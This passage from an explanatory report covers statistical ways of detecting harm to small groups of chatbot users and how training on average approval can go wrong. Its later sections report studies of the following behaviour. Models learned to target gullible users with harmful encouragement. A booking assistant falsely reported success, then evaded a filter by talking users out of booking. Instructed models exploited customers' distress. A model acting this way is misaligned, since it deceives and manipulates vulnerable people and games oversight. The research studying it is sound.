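It also doesn't solve the problem of very small groups. Wager and Athey's guarantees require every split to leave some minimum share of people on each side. If the minimum is 5%, a tree can't separate a 2% group in one step and must first find a larger group that contains it. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) shows that without a minimum, trees often create tiny groups because of random noise, and their estimates for some kinds of people can be badly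 wrong even in very large samples. Honest splitting doesn't remove this error. In simulations with 1,000 people and no true effect, estimates were most accurate for people with characteristics near the middle of the range and least accurate for those at the extremes, where the loneliest and heaviest users are. These results concern single trees. Averaging many trees reduces the noise, but the main guarantees for forests still depend on a minimum share or a similar condition.

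### Why later use is a misleading way to group people

Companies often want to know how an update affects heavy users. Comparing heavy users who received the update with heavy users who did not can mislead, because the update may change who becomes a heavy user. If it does, the two groups are no longer alike, even though the company assigned the update at random.

Suppose each arm of a test has 1,000 people, of whom 900 are content and score 70 for well-being, and 100 are lonely and score 40. The update doesn't change anyone's well-being, but it makes the chatbot more appealing to lonely people.

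| | Without the update | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| Content heavy users | 90 | 90 |
| Lonely heavy users | 10 | 60 |
| Average score of heavy users | 67 | 58 |
| Average score of other users | 67 | 68.6 |
| Average score of everyone | 67 | 67 |

The update seems to harm heavy users by 9 points and benefit everyone else, though it did neither. The opposite error is also possible, since an update that harmed heavy users might attract so many cheerful people to heavy use that the group's average rose.

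Selecting or comparing people by something the treatment could have affected can bias a study's results, and so can statistically adjusting for it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often make this mistake without noticing. The early analysis of the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues has this weakness because it adjusted for minutes of use during the trial.

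Grouping people by what they tell the chatbot is just as risky. A warmer version might encourage more people to mention suicidal thoughts, including some whose thoughts are fleeting. The users the company flagged as suicidal would then look healthier on average with the warmer version, whether or not it helped any of them.

The simplest remedy is to measure use before the test begins. In an experiment on Snap's advertising system, Cai and Wang found that the number of days in the past week a person had viewed recommended stories explained differences in effect better than any other characteristic. People who had viewed none hardly responded, while those who had viewed them every day were the most likely to show very large effects. But this characteristic explained at most about 19% of the variation in effects. Earlier use also can't identify people who become heavy users because of the update,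 and they may be the people a company most needs to worry about.

Another remedy is to randomise the amount of use. A company could limit some users to half an hour a day, others to an hour, and leave the rest without a limit. To measure the effect of the limits, it should compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored their limit or used another chatbot instead, because those who obey may differ from those who don't. It would be unethical to make light users talk to a chatbot for five hours a day, so the most useful experiments would probably reduce use among heavy users.

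Principal stratification, which the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002, groups people by how they would behave both with and without the update. Someone might be a heavy user either way, only with the update, only without it, or neither way. The update cannot move people between these groups, so comparing outcomes within a group is fair. But nobody can see how a person would have behaved under the other version, so the company has to make assumptions about who belongs in which group.

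Suppose the update makes nobody in the table use the chatbot less. Then the 100 people who would be heavy users without the update would also be heavy users with it. The update drew in the other 50 of the 150 heavy users, but the company can't tell which 50 they are. If they are all lonely, the update had no effect on the average score of the people who would be heavy users either way. If they are all content, it lowered that group's average from 67 to 52. The data are therefore compatible with any effect from a loss of 15 points to zero. The simple comparison gave a more precise answer, a loss of 9 points, but it was wrong.

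### People who leave and harms that come late

Outcomes are often missing for the people a system has harmed most. In the running example, suppose everyone in the small group who receives the update feels so bad that they delete the app and never answer the final survey. The average score would be 71 among the remaining users with the update and 69.40 among users without it. The update would appear to raise well-being by 1.60 points, nearly three times its true average effect, because the average would leave out the people it harmed.

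Comparing only the people who answer is another way of grouping people by something the treatment affects. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which researchers emailed American election officials under different names. Officials answered 70.5% of emails with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But officials who would answer only a white sender appeared only in the white-name group, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the name on friendliness.

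A company can at least count how many people leave each arm, even without survey answers. If 2% more people left with the update than without it, that would be a reason to investigate. The company can also recalculate the result on the assumption that everyone who left was doing badly. In the example, giving them a score of 20 would restore the correct average, although a real company would not know which score to use. If a plausible score would turn the measured benefit into a harm, the company doesn't have good evidence of a benefit.

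A two-week test also cannot detect a dependence that takes three months to develop. To detect it, companies can release an update to most users and keep a small random group on the old version for longer. If a service with 10 million users kept 1% of them on the old version, that group would contain 100,000 people. Comparing them with everyone else could detect an average effect as small as about 0.009 SD, and an effect as small as about 0.063 SD in a subgroup of 2% of users. The company would still need to measure well-being, because time spent on the app might rise as people became dependent.

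### Stopping a test when it harms one group

Companies and medical researchers often check results during an experiment and stop early if the treatment seems harmful. These checks usually measure the average effect. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial of 2,000 people in which the treatment harmed 10% of participants by one standard deviation and had no effect on the others. A standard check halfway through stopped the trial less than 20% of the time. A check on only the people at risk would have stopped it more than 99% of the time, despite using a tenth of the data. If the treatment also benefits the majority, as in the running example, a check on the average is even less likely to stop the experiment.

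Investigators usually don't know who is at risk, so Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH to estimate this from the results so far. It predicts the effect on each participant with a causal forest or a similar tool, leaving out that participant's own outcome so that a chance bad outcome doesn't count twice. It then uses the prediction and its uncertainty to calculate the probability that the treatment harms people like that participant. Finally, it repeats the standard check, giving more weight to participants with a higher probability of harm.

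The researchers tried CLASH on data from a technology company's 2022 test of a software update with 500,000 users in eight regions. The update made a measure of bad experiences much worse in one region, slightly worse in three and better in two, with no significant effect in the other two. With checks after every 20,000 users, CLASH stopped the test after 40,000 users, while the standard method took 60,000. A check of only the worst-affected region also took 40,000.

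The result is encouraging, but a region is easier to find than a small group of vulnerable people. In the main simulations, the harmed group was always at least about 12.5% of participants. CLASH also performed poorly in very small trials and when there were hundreds of characteristics. A chatbot company could easily have that many if it used its users' past conversations, so it would probably have to reduce those conversations to a few measures, such as signs of loneliness, before running the test.

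Adam and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, investigators might stop the test for everyone if the harm is serious, stop it only for the affected group if the harm is milder, or continue if the benefits are much more important. Someone who judges by the average and someone who limits individual losses could respond differently to the same alarm. If the company stops the test for only one group, it must correct its final estimate of the average effect, because that group will have contributed less data.

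### Requiring evidence that a group is safe

In most tests, the company releases an update unless it finds significant harm. An update that harms a small group is therefore more likely to pass if the test measures the effect on that group imprecisely. With ten members of the group in each arm and an SD of 20 points, the margin of error for the effect on them is about 17.5 points either way. If the estimate were zero, the company could report no significant harm even though the true effect might be a loss of 17 points.

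A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the company. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Before releasing an update, a chatbot company could set the largest average loss it would accept for a subgroup. It would release the update only if the 95% confidence interval for the average effect on that group excluded any larger loss. A small test would usually fail because its confidence interval would be too wide.

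The table shows how many people a company would need for an 80% chance of passing if the update has no effect on the group.

| Largest acceptable loss | Members of the group in each arm | People in each arm if the group is 2% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About 250 | About 12,500 |
| 2 points | About 1,570 | About 78,000 |
| 1 point | About 6,300 | About 314,000 |

A company that can identify the group could recruit 1,570 members of the group for each arm, without testing people outside it, and stop early if the members seemed to be getting worse. A smaller company might manage this even if it could never run a test with 78,000 people per arm.

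Requiring an update to pass in every group can block harmless updates. If a company tested 20 separate groups and a harmless update had an 80% chance of passing in each, it would pass in all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising that 1% to 80% would take about 2.3 times as many people in each group. So the company has to decide before testing which groups matter most, and that choice is partly ethical. Choosing teenagers and people with a history of depression would give them strong protection but would do nothing for a middle-aged man with no diagnosis who becomes delusional.

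Even within the chosen groups, the test limits only the average loss. If an update raised the scores of 90% of lonely users by 3 points and lowered the rest by 20, their average would still rise by 0.7 points. With enough participants, the update would pass a test with any of these margins, despite making one lonely user in ten much worse off.

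## How many people are made worse off?

A company could test an update on all its users, with perfect records and no dropouts, and still not know the harm rate, which is the share of people the update made worse off. The test produces a set of results for each version, but each person appears in only one set, so the company can't tell how she would have fared with the other version. Statisticians call this partial identification, because even unlimited data can only narrow the harm rate to a range.

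### The range for a yes-or-no outcome

Suppose the company asks users after a month whether they are doing well. Without the update 75% say yes, and with it 80% do. Each user is one of four types, and the table shows two ways to divide users among them that would both produce these results.

| Type of user | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | 75% | 55% |
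| Does well only with the update | 5% | 25% |
| Does well only without the update | 0% | 20% |
| Does badly either way | 20% | 0% |

The update may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed 20% of users and helped 25%. It can't have harmed more than 20%, because everyone it harmed is now doing badly, and only 20% of users with the update are doing badly.

Write p₀ for the share who do well without the update and p₁ for the share who do well with it. Then the harm rate is

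- at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative
- at most p₀ or 1 − p₁, whichever is smaller.

If fewer people do well with the update than without it, the update must have harmed at least as many people as the difference between those two numbers. Every harmed user does well without the update and badly with it, so the number harmed can't exceed the number who do well without it or the number who do badly with it.

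The range is narrow when bad outcomes are rare. If an update raised the weekly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%, and the bad outcome is showing those signs, the update harmed between 0.03% and 0.18% of users. Among 800 million users, that is between 240,000 and 1.44 million people.

A scale from 0 to 100 usually gives a much wider range of possible harm rates. The scores in the running example happen to fix the rate at 2%, because nobody scores as low as 20 without the update and nobody scores as high as 71. Real scores overlap, and if those in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same test would be compatible with any harm rate from about 0.6% to 98%. At the upper end, nearly everyone's score would fall slightly while just under 2% of users moved from the bottom of the scale to the top. Even if only losses of at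 least ten points counted, the upper limit would be about 79%.

### What knowing groups adds

Now suppose the company can divide its users into two groups before the test, and the yes-or-no results are as follows.

| Group | Share of users | Do well without → with the update | Share of the group harmed | Contribution to the overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 90% | 76% → 84% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 14.4% |
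| Smaller | 10% | 66% → 44% | 22% to 56% | 2.2% to 5.6% |
| All users | 100% | 75% → 80% | | 2.2% to 20% |

The totals are the same as before, but the company now knows that the update harmed at least 2.2% of its users. The upper limit is still 20% because each group's upper limit is the share of that group who do badly with the update, and together these people make up 20% of all users.

The upper limit falls when few members of some group were doing well without the update, because only those members could be made worse off. Suppose the smaller group went from 30% to 20% and the larger group from 80% to about 86.7%, which again leaves the totals unchanged. The update could then have harmed at most 30% of the smaller group, and the overall range would be 1% to 15%.

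The company applies the two limits to each kind of user it can distinguish, then averages the results. Kallus proved that this gives the tightest possible range without adding assumptions. The range shrinks to a single value only if users' characteristics predict the outcome with certainty under at least one of the two versions. In a simulation, it narrowed from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the characteristics became better predictors.

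Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment on helping unemployed people find work. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found a job within six months. Judging by the totals alone, the switch might have harmed nobody. Once Kallus took the participants' characteristics into account, the lower limit on the share harmed was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. So some people who would have found work with private counselling must have stayed unemployed with public counselling.

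However, the method can prove harm only if some recognisable kind of user loses on average. The lower limit is those users' average loss multiplied by their share of the population. If every subgroup effect is zero or positive, the lower limit is zero, no matter how many people the update harmed.

### Estimating the harm rate

To calculate the range from real data, a company has to estimate how each kind of user fares with each version. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, developed a method for yes-or-no outcomes that assumes only random assignment:

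1. Use separate data to predict each participant's chance of doing well with and without the update.
2. Sort participants into four groups according to the most confident prediction: well with the update, badly with it, well without it, or badly without it.
3. Count the actual outcomes in each group, apply the two limits and add up the results.

These four groups give as narrow a range as using every characteristic in full, if the predictions are accurate. Poor predictions widen the range, but it is still correct if the trial is large enough. A company therefore doesn't have to trust its prediction model, which helps considerably when the model comes from the team that wants to release the update.

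Other methods produce a narrower range by assuming something about how the two outcomes are related. The table shows the results for the groups above under two such assumptions.

| Assumption about users in the same group | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% to 20% |
| Those who would do well without the update are at least as likely as the others to do well with it | 2.2% to 14.6% |
| Those who would do well without the update are exactly as likely as the others to do well with it | 14.6% |

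The last row comes from multiplying the share who do well without the update by the share who do badly with it, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent within each group. This gives 0.76 × 0.16 = 12.2% in the larger group and 0.66 × 0.56 = 37.0% in the smaller one, or 14.6% overall. Liang and Wu reject such assumptions because no trial can test them. Wu and colleagues are more willing to use them, and suggest asking experts how closely the two outcomes are likely to be related.

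The weaker assumption, in the middle row, is often plausible because healthy and sociable people tend to do well under most conditions. But a chattier chatbot might comfort users who have nobody to talk to and distract users who have friends. Users who would do well without it would then be the most likely to do badly with it, so the true harm rate could be above 14.6%.

Jin and Egami applied a cap on harm to a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories. This cap also needs no assumption about how the outcomes are related, but it does require future users to come from the same population as the people in the trial. A company that tested an update on adults could not rely on the cap after the chatbot became popular with teenagers.

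### Tracing how the harm arises

An update may harm users directly, through the conversations, or indirectly, by changing how they spend their time. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate harm rate for each route. For a chatbot, the direct harm rate might be the share of users whom the update would make worse off if they spent as much time with friends as they would have without it. The indirect harm rate would then be the share made worse off by the change in time with friends, given that they have the update.

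The direct and indirect harm rates need not add up to the total harm rate. In an example adapted from Yan and colleagues, the new conversations harm half of users, but these users also see their friends more, which restores their well-being. The other half benefit from the conversations but lose that benefit because they see their friends less. The update leaves nobody worse off overall, so the total harm rate is zero, but the direct and indirect rates are both 50%.

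The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** a user's recorded outcome is the one she would have whenever she received that version and spent that much time with friends.
- **Sequential ignorability:** among users with the same recorded characteristics, no unrecorded cause of well-being is related to which version they received or to how much time they spent with friends.
- **Overlap:** similar users appear under both versions, with comparable amounts of time with friends.

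Random assignment guarantees that the version a user gets is unrelated to other causes of well-being, but time with friends is not randomly assigned and may be related to them. A breakup might reduce both a user's well-being and the time she spends with friends, and the analysis would attribute all of her unhappiness to the lost time. Even when the assumptions hold, the method gives only a range for the direct harm rate, because that rate depends on a situation nobody experiences, in which a user has the update but keeps the social life she would have had without it. The results could suggest which part of an update to change, but the company would still need to test the changed version.

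### Which moral criteria need the harm rate

A company can apply most of the moral criteria without knowing how the update changes each person's result.

| Criterion | What the company must know | Does a trial supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Average well-being under each option | Yes |
| Priority to the worse off | How many people are at each level under each option | Yes |
| Max-min | The lowest level under each option | Yes, if the trial includes the worst-off person |
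| Minimum level | How many people are below the line, and how far, under each option | Yes |
| Cap on the harm rate | How many people lose | Only a range |
| Limit on individual losses | The largest loss to any one person | Only a range |
| Partial aggregation | How large each person's gain or loss is | Only a range |

The missing link between the two outcomes matters once a company counts harming someone as worse than failing to help someone. Suppose it gives each harmed user w times the weight of each user who benefits. In the example where 75% of users do well without the update and 80% with it, the benefit rate is always five percentage points higher than the harm rate, so

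benefit rate − w × harm rate = 5% − (w − 1) × harm rate.

If w is 1, the decision depends only on the average effect. If w is 2, the update passes only if the harm rate is below 5%, but the trial shows only that the rate is between zero and 20%.

The company then needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. If w is 1.4, the update's score could be anywhere from −3 to +5. A company that looked only at the worst case would cancel the update, because −3 is worse than doing nothing. A company that wanted to minimise its greatest possible regret would release it, because cancelling could forgo 5 points, while releasing could lose only 3. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that choosing between such rules is an extra subjective judgment, and that more trial data will not remove the disagreement.

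### Should it matter who would have done well anyway?

Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that people need to know about individual harm to make good decisions. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl think everyone would welcome the harmless version, but the other would frighten patients who don't urgently need relief.

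Their main example adds a survey of patients who were free to choose. In the trial, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. In the survey, 70% of each sex take the drug, with these survival rates:

| | Those who take the drug | Those who avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 70% |
| Women | 27% | 70% |

For men, the two sources together give an exact harm rate:

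1. Men who choose the drug and survive are 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men.
2. In the trial, 49% of men survive with the drug, so these men account for all the survivors. Every man who would avoid the drug must therefore die if he receives it.
3. Men who avoid the drug and survive are 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men, and the drug would have killed them.

Similar calculations show that the drug saves 49% of men and 28% of women, and that it harms no women. The trial alone shows no difference between the sexes. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation and that men face a serious decision. The calculations assume that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that a drug has the same effect on someone who chooses it as on someone assigned it. A chatbot company could meet the first condition by assigning versions to some randomly selected users and letting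 others choose. The second is more doubtful, because a user who picks a companion's personality may respond to it differently from one who finds it switched on.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), and argue that nobody should use it in practice. In Mueller and Pearl's own example, giving harm extra weight can lead to more deaths. If a doctor gives a man the drug kills more than about 2.3 times the weight of a man it saves, the harm to 21% outweighs the benefit to 49%. The doctor then withholds the drug, and men's survival rate falls from 49% to 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that when the outcome is death, giving extra weight to this kind of harm usually means more people die. They add that a patient almost never learns whether he was one of those harmed, so nobody can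 check directly whether such a policy worked.

Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish counterfactual harm, where a person does worse than she would have done otherwise, from interventionist harm, where people with her known characteristics do worse on average. They think interventionist harm may be closer to medical practice. If two treatments do equally well in trials, a doctor who prescribes either one meets the usual standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. Sarvet and Stensrud do not endorse either approach in their 2023 article, but in their *Rejoinder* (2024) to Mueller and Pearl they argue that detecting harm never requires counterfactual reasoning. Among men who would avoid the drug, 70% survive without it and none survive with it, so the average effect in that subgroup is enough to reveal the danger. They prove that combining a trial with a survey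 shows counterfactual harm only when the average effect is harmful either among people who would choose the treatment or among those who would avoid it.

This reply is strong because the doctor can also act on it. Among men who choose for themselves, 70% already survive, which is as high as Mueller and Pearl's figure for a doctor who could identify and spare every man the drug would kill.

*The Application Matters* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, has a simpler example against giving harm extra weight. Someone who must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun may switch to one with seven chambers. Each gun has one bullet, so switching lowers the risk of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7. If the two guns' results are independent, the chance that the new gun kills a player who would have survived the old one is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the chance that it spares a player the old one would have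 killed is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. Anyone who gives the first outcome more than 1.2 times the weight of the second should refuse to switch, which is absurd.

Defenders of giving harm extra weight can answer that the player risks only her own life, while an update harms some users for the benefit of others. But if nobody can tell in advance who will lose, every user faces the same kind of gamble as the player. If the company can predict who will lose, the subgroup effects already show the harm. Mueller and Pearl make a stronger argument when they treat signs of individual harm as a reason to search for what the affected people have in common. Such a search could make a drug that saves some patients and kills others much more useful, but it could not do the same for a drug that has no effect on anyone.

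### The worst-affected share of users

A company that wants to look beyond the average could report the average effect among the worst-affected 2% or 10% of users. A trial can't measure this figure because it depends on individual effects, which can't be observed. But the company can predict each user's effect from characteristics it recorded beforehand, then measure the average effect among the 2% or 10% with the worst predictions. Kallus shows that the true figure is at least as bad as this one, provided the company has estimated the subgroup effects correctly.

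In the running example, the result depends heavily on what the company knows about its users.

| What the company can recognise | Worst-affected 2% | Worst-affected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly who is in the small group | −20 | −3.2 |
| A sign that 10% of users show, including the whole small group | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Nothing related to vulnerability | +0.58 | +0.58 |

If the company includes all its users, the measure is the average effect. As the share of users included shrinks, the measure approaches the effect on the worst-affected group the company can recognise. Choosing the share is therefore partly a moral decision, like choosing how much priority to give the worse off. The company should make it before seeing the results.

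A favourable figure is weak evidence of safety, as the last row of the table shows. In the yes-or-no example with two groups, the share doing well falls by 22 percentage points in the worst-affected tenth that the company can identify. Among the tenth who are actually worst affected, it could fall by anywhere from 22 to 100 points. Kallus notes that for outcomes on an unlimited scale, subgroup effects put no limit on how badly the worst-affected people might fare.

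An alarming figure may exaggerate the harm if the company uses the same data to rank users and to measure the effect. Causal forests avoid this by using separate data for each. Even a reliable figure is an average, so a loss of 3.2 points in the worst-affected tenth could mean that everyone in it lost 3.2 points, or that a fifth of them lost 20 points and the rest gained one.

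## What happens when a model is trained on average approval

Companies use averages to train chatbots as well as to test them. In training, the developer adjusts the model to raise the average rating of its replies. If some users approve of replies that harm them, training can teach the model to give those users harmful replies. In simulations, this has happened even when such users made up only 2% of the total.

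### How many people's ratings become one reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores should make 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) as close as possible to the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B.
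3. The developer trains the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step removes differences between people by giving each answer a single score, whoever is judging it. The method treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. In the earlier example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users slightly prefer a new option (a utility of +1) and 30% strongly dislike it (−20). The same formula, applied to one user's utilities, implies that someone with the slight preference picks the new option 73% of the time, while someone who dislikes it almost never does. Overall, users pick the new option 0.7 × 0.73 = 51% of the time, so it scores about 0.047 higher than the old one, even though its average utility is −5.3. A dislike of −2,000 would produce the same score, because users at −20 already reject the new option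 almost every time.

More generally, Aouad and colleagues show that, under a simplifying assumption about the data, the method gives more weight to users whose choices are less predictable. For a single comparison, someone who picks each answer half the time gets about 25 times the weight of someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time.

The third step can magnify a small gap in scores. In an idealised version, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × gap), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. At β = 50, a gap of 0.047 multiplies the odds of the new option over the old one by about ten.

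Pooling alone would push the chatbot towards the same kind of answer for everybody. But companies can also train on ratings from their own users, which cost nothing to collect. The model then has some information about the person who will rate its reply, and can learn what each kind of user rewards. It usually has no information about a paid annotator, so from those ratings it can learn only what pleases annotators in general.

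### Learning to target 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, as the chatbot and used another copy of it to play most of the users. In the "therapy-talk" setting, each user had a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence. The chatbot read a short profile and a message, then replied, and the simulated user rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated this with new conversations.

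At first, all the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win good ratings from them. Before training, the model had behaved well with these users, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them to act on their worst impulses. In one example, it told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever, and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

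The researchers then made most users reward good advice. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers showed the trained model two profiles that differed only in the user's character traits, it gave the harmful reply only to the gullible user.

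The model could identify gameable users without the word "gullible". In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the word with an arbitrary sign, making gameable users like red and the others like blue. The model learned to target gameable users even faster. In another test, both kinds of user began with identical profiles and messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so targeting can also harm people who would never have rewarded the harmful behavior.

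Similar problems appeared in other settings and in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. For instance, a booking assistant whose tool always failed learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded.

The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers designed the gameable ones to reward harmful replies. The results therefore show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real users would give it. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model might be better at recognising harm, but also at recognising which users will reward it.

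### Why a higher average rewards targeting

Some invented ratings show why this training leads to targeting.

| Reply | Rating from 98% of users | Rating from 2% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 8 | 3 |
| Encouragement to do something harmful | 2 | 9 |

If the model gives everyone honest advice, the average rating is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90. If it encourages everyone, the average is 2.14. But if it gives honest advice to the 98% and encouragement to the 2%, the average is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02, which is the highest possible.

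The size of the small group affects how much the model gains from targeting it, but not which reply its members rate highest. If the group were 0.1% of users, targeting it would still raise the average, though by only 0.006 points. A rarer group also gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting was fading at the smallest shares they tested.

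The model also doesn't need to be certain that a user is gameable. With these ratings, encouragement gains 6 points if she is and loses 6 if she isn't, so it raises the expected rating whenever the probability that she is gameable exceeds 50%. When 2% of users are gameable, a sign must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to push the probability above 50%. A user's account of her life might well contain such a sign, particularly if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

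An A/B test on ratings would make the targeted model look even better, with no change for 98% of users and a gain of 6 points for the rest. The problem is using approval as the measure, because a model that raised average well-being by treating users differently would give each user whatever was best for her.

### Safeguards during training

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was shrinking.

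The same tests were also poor at detecting targeting in models trained without this safeguard. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. A general test is unlikely to include the kind of user who triggers the harmful replies.

The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. This behaviour is harder to detect and could still earn a good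 rating.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Later evidence from real products is indirect. The closest case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for which OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This supports the idea that training on user approval can make a widely used model too agreeable. OpenAI did not report that the model treated vulnerable users differently, so the case is not evidence of targeting.

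Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users' ratings depended on whether the users seemed to notice the harm. Ratings were well below average when a conversation showed that someone had acted against their own values or made a judgment that wasn't really theirs, often with signs of regret, but above average when someone had apparently adopted a false belief. People who believe something false generally don't know it, so they can approve of a conversation that misled them.

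However, developers don't have to train directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that undermine users' judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and scored them with the reward model. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring replies didn't much change the share that undermined users' judgment. So this reward model didn't encourage the behaviour in the way raw ratings might, but it didn't reliably discourage it either.

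Current models can use a person's vulnerability against them when given a hidden goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, secretly instructed 15 models to steer customers towards a particular option, such as a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve models used customers' distress or money problems to push the option. The nine open models exploited customers in this way 10.4 percentage points more often when customers mentioned financial strain than when they said money was no issue. But customers who said they didn't understand the subject faced slightly less exploitation than those who said they did. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever pushed the hidden goal.

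The models in this study were instructed to behave this way, so the study doesn't show that training on approval produces targeting. But a model that can already exploit a confession of distress has less to learn if users' ratings reward doing so. Automatic filters might also miss such replies. Language models without special training for the task identified them with an average accuracy of at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

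### How companion chatbots treat attached users

If products had learned to exploit their most dependent users, we might expect them to treat those users differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1. Users donated the Replika and Character.AI transcripts. The GPT-4.1 transcripts came from a study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks.

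The researchers used a language model to label what users disclosed and how the chatbot replied, then estimated the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of disclosure. The table compares strongly attached users with less attached ones, and users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness with other users. The differences are in percentage points.

| Chatbot | Strongly attached users | Users at high psychological risk |
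|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Less advice (−19) and more warmth (+10) when they asked for help | Fewer follow-up questions (−27) when events had upset them |
| Character.AI | More emotional validation (+22) when events had upset them | No significant difference when they were distressed |
| Replika | More advice (+28) when events had upset them | More follow-up questions (+26) and less agreement with their beliefs (−13) when they disclosed inner distress |

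The products followed no common pattern. GPT-4.1 gave attached users less advice and Replika gave them more, though in response to different kinds of message. Replika also questioned high-risk users more and agreed with them less, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had learned to flatter vulnerable people.

Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. Some groups were very small, with only 12 conversations from less attached Replika users, and none of the differences in the table passed their strictest statistical test. They also found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over time, a drop of roughly 7 to 8 percentage points a week. This result rests on more data, but they did not establish whether fewer questions left users worse off. They also stress that their method cannot show what a company trained its model to do.

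### Training for the worst-off group

Several methods change how training combines people's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the max-min criterion to groups of people who rate answers. It learns a separate reward for each group, then looks for the model that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model).

Here a larger β means a stronger penalty. A group with unusual preferences no longer loses influence just for being small. However, according to *MPO* (2025), training several reward models and balancing competing aims makes the method expensive and unstable.

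It can also make the model worse for most people. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, warns that concentrating on the worst-served group often harms average performance. It offers a compromise that minimises

(1 − χ) × (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ × (largest loss of any group).

A group's loss measures how badly the model fits its preferences. χ ranges from 0, where only the average loss counts, to 1, where only the worst-served group's loss counts. In an invented example, one model has a loss of 0.2 for 98% of users and 0.9 for the other 2%, while a second has losses of 0.4 and 0.5 for the same two groups. Weighted by group size, the average loss is 0.21 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. The second model scores better under the formula once χ exceeds about 0.32, although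 its loss for 98% of users is twice as high.

### Allowing for different preferences

Other methods are designed to stop disagreement from distorting the pooled reward. The "sign estimator" of Aouad and colleagues ignores the size of the majority for each pair of answers and chooses scores that match as many individual choices as possible. In a test with 200 simulated people, the standard method's results differed from their true average preference in about 12% of comparisons, and the sign estimator's in about 8%.

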